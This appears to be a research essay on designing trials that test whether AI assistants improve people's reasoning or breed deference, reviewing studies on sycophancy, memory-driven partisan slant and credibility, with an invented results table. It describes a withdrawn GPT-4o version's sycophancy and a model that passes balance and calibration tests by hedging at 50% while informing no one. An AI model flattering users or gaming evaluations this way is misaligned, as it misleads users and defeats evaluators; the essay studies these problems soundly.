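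How credible users find an AI assistant may depend more on the users than on the assistant's style. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found it depended mainly on characteristics such as their acceptance of the scientific consensus and their prior familiarity with ChatGPT, and less on the features of its replies. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the replies may have been too similar to show how much a very different assistant would matter. Users can also find an inaccurate reply credible, so these results don't measure accuracy.

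A test can also miss a fault because it leaves out the situation in which the fault appears. He and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 because it was too sycophantic. On contested opinions, its Martingale score was 0.070 when it reasoned step by step, compared with 0.067 for a later version. The two tests used somewhat different instructions, but the score gave no sign of the sycophancy. That isn't surprising, since the test included no user to flatter. Sending a model the opening messages of real users, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, is a better test of sycophancy, though it can't show how people will respond.

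None of these projects tested whether a model's score predicts how well people reason after using it. Comparing a handful of models wouldn't settle the question, because with only six, the correlation between their scores and their effects on people would have to be above about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

### Balanced answers that leave people no better informed

A model can do well on many of these tests by saying very little. If it summarises both sides of every question and always gives a probability of 50%, it shows no entrenchment and passes every flip test, because it gives everyone the same answer. It is even calibrated if half of the claims are true. But a user who asks whether a treatment works doesn't learn which answer is more likely.

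Counting the arguments on each side can be just as misleading. Suppose a user gives a claim a 50% chance, and the model lists three arguments for it and three against. Each argument in favour is weak, describing evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true. Each argument against is strong, describing evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is false. If the six pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should fall from 1:1 to

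1.2³ ÷ 5³ = 1.728 ÷ 125 ≈ 0.014

which is a probability of about 1.4%. A user who counts the arguments instead of weighing them will stay at 50%. The answer would look perfectly balanced to a tester who also counted, and every statement in it could be true.

This kind of balance may even entrench people's views. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval, so two people with opposite views might both feel supported by the same even-handed answer. A model that scores poorly on a test of balance may still help its users, as the partisan assistants did when their slant made people more careful.

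Forethought's proposed penalty for evasive hedging would catch some empty answers, and a Brier score would catch a model that always says 50%, but neither would measure whether the user had understood anything. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes checking this more directly, by testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a subject after talking to an AI about related ones. If they get systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them, however balanced its answers look. Even if they don't get worse, the AI's balance hasn't helped them unless they do better than people who never used it.

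## Designing a trial that separates better reasoning from deference

A trial that separates better reasoning from deference needs to control whether the AI is right, test people after the AI is taken away, and use questions on which people have a political side to defend. Shaw and Nave did only the first of these, and Liu and colleagues did only the second.

One such trial would need about 940 adults to judge political claims such as "the US murder rate was lower in 2024 than in 1994". Each claim comes with a list of eight short documents, some more reliable than others. People choose four to read, rate the quality of each, and estimate the probability that the claim is true. Researchers can measure biased search from people's choice of documents and, separately, biased interpretation from their ratings.

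Each participant judges 12 claims alone, 12 with whatever help their group gets, 12 alone later the same day, and 12 alone four weeks later. Researchers vary the order of the four sets of claims across participants, so that higher scores on an easy set aren't mistaken for improvement.

### Before any contact with an AI

Half of the participants should lean left and half right, and the facts should support each side equally often. If everyone leaned left, an assistant that favoured right-wing claims would seem to reduce bias. Researchers should ask about people's views at recruitment and again a week later, and measure change from the second answer, because extreme first answers are partly due to chance.

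For each claim in the assisted stage, people give a probability and their reasons before they see any help. The starting belief matters because it affects how people respond to an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) analysed 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI's recommendation. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the AI agreed, but changed them much more when it disagreed.

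Explaining a belief might change it before the assistant does anything. *Just the facts* offers some evidence against this. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10.3 points among people who rated their belief before setting out their evidence, and by 10.9 among those who rated it afterwards. But the comparison could have missed a difference smaller than six or seven points. People may also defend an answer once they have given it. Researchers can check for this by skipping the opening questions on a random quarter of the claims and seeing whether people's final answers differ.

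### Four kinds of help

Researchers assign each person at random to one of four groups. The no-AI group has only the documents. The default group can also talk to a widely used model without special instructions. The challenge group talks to the same model, which is instructed to find the weakest step in the person's reasoning and ask about it before giving an opinion. This is different from always disagreeing, which in Rahman and colleagues' experiment led half of the people who were right to change their minds. The page group reads a static page of facts.

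A comparison group that only reads a page of facts shows how much of an assistant's effect comes from the facts alone. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied 375 people who believed a myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Compared with an unrelated AI chat, a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet challenged the myth left belief 37 points lower, and a textbook passage of similar length left it 27 points lower. Without the textbook group, the researchers might have credited the conversation with a change that reading could mostly have produced. In a newer experiment with 903 people in *Just the facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat.

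The groups didn't get exactly the same facts in either experiment. Researchers can come closer by pairing participants who have the same leaning. A language model lists the factual claims from one person's conversation with an assistant and turns them into a page for the other person to read. Half of the pages should be based on conversations with each assistant. Both people in a pair then get the same facts, although the reader gets facts that were given in response to the other person's reasons.

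Everyone in the trial should also get the same fixed time for each claim. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), people spent three minutes longer with a chatbot than with a single AI-written message, so any advantage for the chatbot could have come from extra time thinking about the subject.

### Mistakes on purpose

For each person, researchers pick three of the 12 assisted claims at random and secretly instruct the assistant to argue for the wrong answer. The pages based on those conversations repeat the mistakes. Researchers assign the mistakes at random because an AI's natural mistakes are probably more common on hard claims, where people would do badly anyway. With random mistakes, the same claim comes with good help for some people and bad help for others.

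A 25% error rate is a compromise. If the assistant were wrong half the time, people might soon learn to distrust it. If it were wrong 2% of the time, a group of 188 people would face only about 45 mistakes, compared with 564 at 25%. One drawback is that a model told to defend a falsehood may refuse or argue badly, so researchers need to read a sample of the transcripts.

Researchers also shouldn't leave people misinformed for a month, so everyone gets the right answers to the assisted claims after the same-day test. Discovering that the assistant was wrong may make people more careful, which is one reason to test them both before and after the correction.

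### Testing people alone

The unaided tests have to use new claims, because a lasting change of belief doesn't show better reasoning. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, people who had discussed a myth with the AI still believed it less two months later than people who had chatted about something else. But their belief in the other 15 myths in the survey had hardly changed, and the three groups did not differ significantly on those.

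An AI can also change people's decisions without improving their understanding. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The conversation changed how people's expectations affected their spending but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

The no-AI group also has to take the later test. Among Corbett and Tangen's participants who had only the unrelated chat, average belief in the myth fell from 89 to 75 over two months. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the AI with a decline that partly happens without it. A fifth of that group had dropped out by then, compared with 8% of the textbook group, and such uneven losses can distort a comparison.

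The number of participants depends on how much scores vary. Suppose people's true accuracy typically differs by 10 percentage points, and luck on a 12-claim test adds another 14. Together these give a standard deviation of about 17.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, researchers need

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × 17.3² ÷ 5² ≈ 188

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance at the usual level of significance. If a fifth of people drop out, each group has to start with 235, or 940 in all.

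### Reading the results

In these invented results, everyone got 60% right at the start.

| Group | With help | When the help was right | When the help was wrong | Alone, same day | Alone, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61% | – | – | 62% | 62% |
| Static page | 68% | 80% | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Default assistant | 74% | 90% | 26% | 60% | 59% |
| Challenging assistant | 74% | 82% | 50% | 69% | 67% |

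The two assistants look equally good while people are using them. But people using the default assistant mostly followed it, whether it was right or wrong, while those using the challenging one caught half of its mistakes. Four weeks later, the challenge group had improved by 7 points and the no-AI group by 2, so the challenge group's unaided gain was 5 points. The default group's was −3. With 188 people in each group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the challenge group's gain is probably real, but the default group's shortfall could be due to chance.

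The page group lets researchers attribute the gain to the challenging assistant's questions. If people who read the page had also scored 67% four weeks later, the facts would have been enough to explain it. If the challenge group had scored 69% on the same day but 62% four weeks later, the benefit would have been temporary.

To find out whether confirmation bias fell, researchers should also split the last column by whether the truth suited the participant's political side. Suppose the no-AI group got 77% right when it did and 47% when it didn't, while the challenge group got 75% and 59%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 16, mostly because people became better at accepting unwelcome truths. It would not be an improvement if the gap had shrunk because people did worse on welcome ones.

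The challenging assistant's users also rejected more good help, so the two assistants tie only because the help was wrong a quarter of the time. If the help were right 98% of the time and people behaved the same way, the default assistant's users would get 89% right and the challenging assistant's users 81%. The default assistant is the better choice for someone who needs one correct answer today, but not for someone who wants to get better at judging evidence, who would do better with the challenging one.

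### A real trial on AI memory

Thaler and Wang's trial, registered in August 2026, tests whether an assistant that remembers a user's opinions makes the user act as if they had confirmation bias. Each participant first spends five minutes telling an AI interviewer what they think of Donald Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and whether they expect public approval of each to rise or fall. They then estimate the probability that each approval rating will rise over the next month.

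About 20% of the planned 1,000 participants make these predictions without help. The rest can ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a prediction and discuss it for three minutes. For about half of them, the assistant can read the earlier interview (memory on), and for the others it can't (memory off).

One prediction, chosen at random, decides whether the participant wins a bonus of up to $2. If *p* is the stated probability of a rise, then

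chance of winning = 1 − (1 − *p*)² if approval rises, or 1 − *p*² if it doesn't

This equals one minus the Brier score, so participants have the best chance of winning if they state the probability they believe.

Thaler and Wang's main hypotheses are that memory will widen the gap between people who expected a rise and people who expected a fall, both in the AI's predictions and in the participants' own. They will also compare Republicans with Democrats, estimate how much weight people give the AI, and ask what people would pay for the memory feature. For each conversation, they generate a second AI prediction from an identical request with the opposite memory setting, to isolate how memory changes the AI's answer.

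The trial should show whether the AI's predictions change when it remembers people's opinions, and whether people follow those predictions, but it is less suited to showing whether anyone reasons worse. Participants state only a direction before using the assistant, so the researchers have to estimate their starting probabilities from the no-AI group, which has itself talked to an AI interviewer. The main analysis leaves out predictions for which people didn't use the assistant, and people who choose to use one that remembers them may differ from those who choose to use one that doesn't. The trial doesn't test participants later without the AI. Accuracy is only an exploratory outcome, and nearly everyone is predicting the same two events. If approval falls on both topics, the group that predicted lower approval will look more accurate, regardless of how well it reasoned.

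The study's results had not appeared by early December 2026. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization*, the researchers had recruited all 1,000 people and were collecting forecasts of the findings until 14 November. Collecting forecasts is worth copying, because a record like Conlon and Schwardmann's shows whether a finding was obvious in advance.

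CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) provides some evidence on the first hypothesis. It describes an audit by Princeton researchers, who sent the same questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the US midterm elections. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These preliminary results suggest the effect on a single answer is small, but the audit didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

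### Practical problems

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about human uplift studies, which measure how access to an AI changes what people can do. The studies these researchers discussed had a median of 110 participants. If the trial above had that many, with 55 in each of two groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

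A model can change during a study without warning. One researcher noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If all the groups take part on the same days, a change affects them equally and the comparison stays fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. Using one fixed version throughout avoids this, but the fixed versions developers offer can differ from the products people use, which have their own instructions and memory.

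People in the no-AI group may also use a chatbot secretly. In the invented results, the default assistant raised assisted accuracy by 13 points over no AI. If 30% of the no-AI group had used a similar assistant, the measured benefit would have been only about 9 points. Cheating would distort the unaided tests more, because people who had come to depend on AI might be the most likely to cheat, and their scores would then overstate their unaided skill. Paskov and colleagues list remedies including restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty for people who admit to cheating. Paying for accuracy makes people try harder but also gives them a reason to cheat. The safest option is to supervise the unaided tests in person, at least for a random part of each group.

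A weak comparison group can make any assistant look good. One of the interviewed researchers pointed out that an AI's benefit is always relative to the tools people had before. A no-AI group without any sources would be unrealistic, but a group using ordinary search engines would now often see AI summaries. Giving everyone the same documents solves this problem, though it makes the task less like real research.

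People also know whether they are talking to an AI, and their expectations can affect how they perform. Researchers can at least describe both assistants in the same words and hide each person's group from whoever scores the written reasons. A novice may get little from an assistant that a regular user finds helpful, so researchers should measure experience beforehand and spread experienced users evenly across the groups.

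The hardest problem is duration. One afternoon with an assistant is very different from a year of daily use, but in a longer study the model has more time to change and participants have more time to use other tools. Paskov and colleagues suggest using the gradual releases that companies often do anyway. If a company gave a random half of its users a mode that challenges them three months early, researchers could test both halves without AI before the rest received it.

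### Who decides what is right

The answer key can also be biased. If the researchers all share one side's politics, a participant may seem to reason better merely by coming to agree with them. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to fit both individual and collective standards for knowledge. But people with different politics often trust different institutions, so collective standards may not settle disputed cases.

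One solution is to have a panel with equal numbers from each side agree on the answers before the trial begins. A claim stays in only if both sides accept the answer, or at least agree in advance on the source that will settle it. But the panel will reject the most disputed claims, which may be the ones people are most biased about. Researchers should publish the rejected claims so that readers can see what the trial left out.

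Forecasting questions avoid much of this problem, because the answer depends on what happens. Trump's supporters and opponents can agree on what a polling average shows, even if they disagree about his policies. Nobody can look up the answer during the test, and the AI can't have memorised it. Researchers don't know the answer either, so they can't plant mistakes, but they can choose at random which outcome the assistant argues for to each participant. Once the outcome is known, the assistant will have been right for about half of the participants.

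The drawback is that luck affects the scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The better forecaster gets the worse Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 165 unrelated events of this kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the first forecaster is better. Asking 1,000 people about the same two events doesn't help, because everyone is scored on the same two outcomes. A trial can instead ask each person to forecast a few events drawn from a large pool.

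Questions that resolve within a month also tend to be narrow. They can test how well someone predicts next month's prices, but not how well they judge whether a 20-year policy will work. The best compromise is probably to use settled facts for the planted mistakes and forecasts as a check that doesn't depend on anyone's answer key.

Neither kind can establish whether a policy is just. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) argue that where there is no clear right answer, the main issue is often how a conversation shapes the person's judgement. For these questions, researchers could compare how strictly people rate the same study when its result suits them and when it doesn't. They could also ask people to state the other side's best argument, and have supporters of that side judge whether they got it right.
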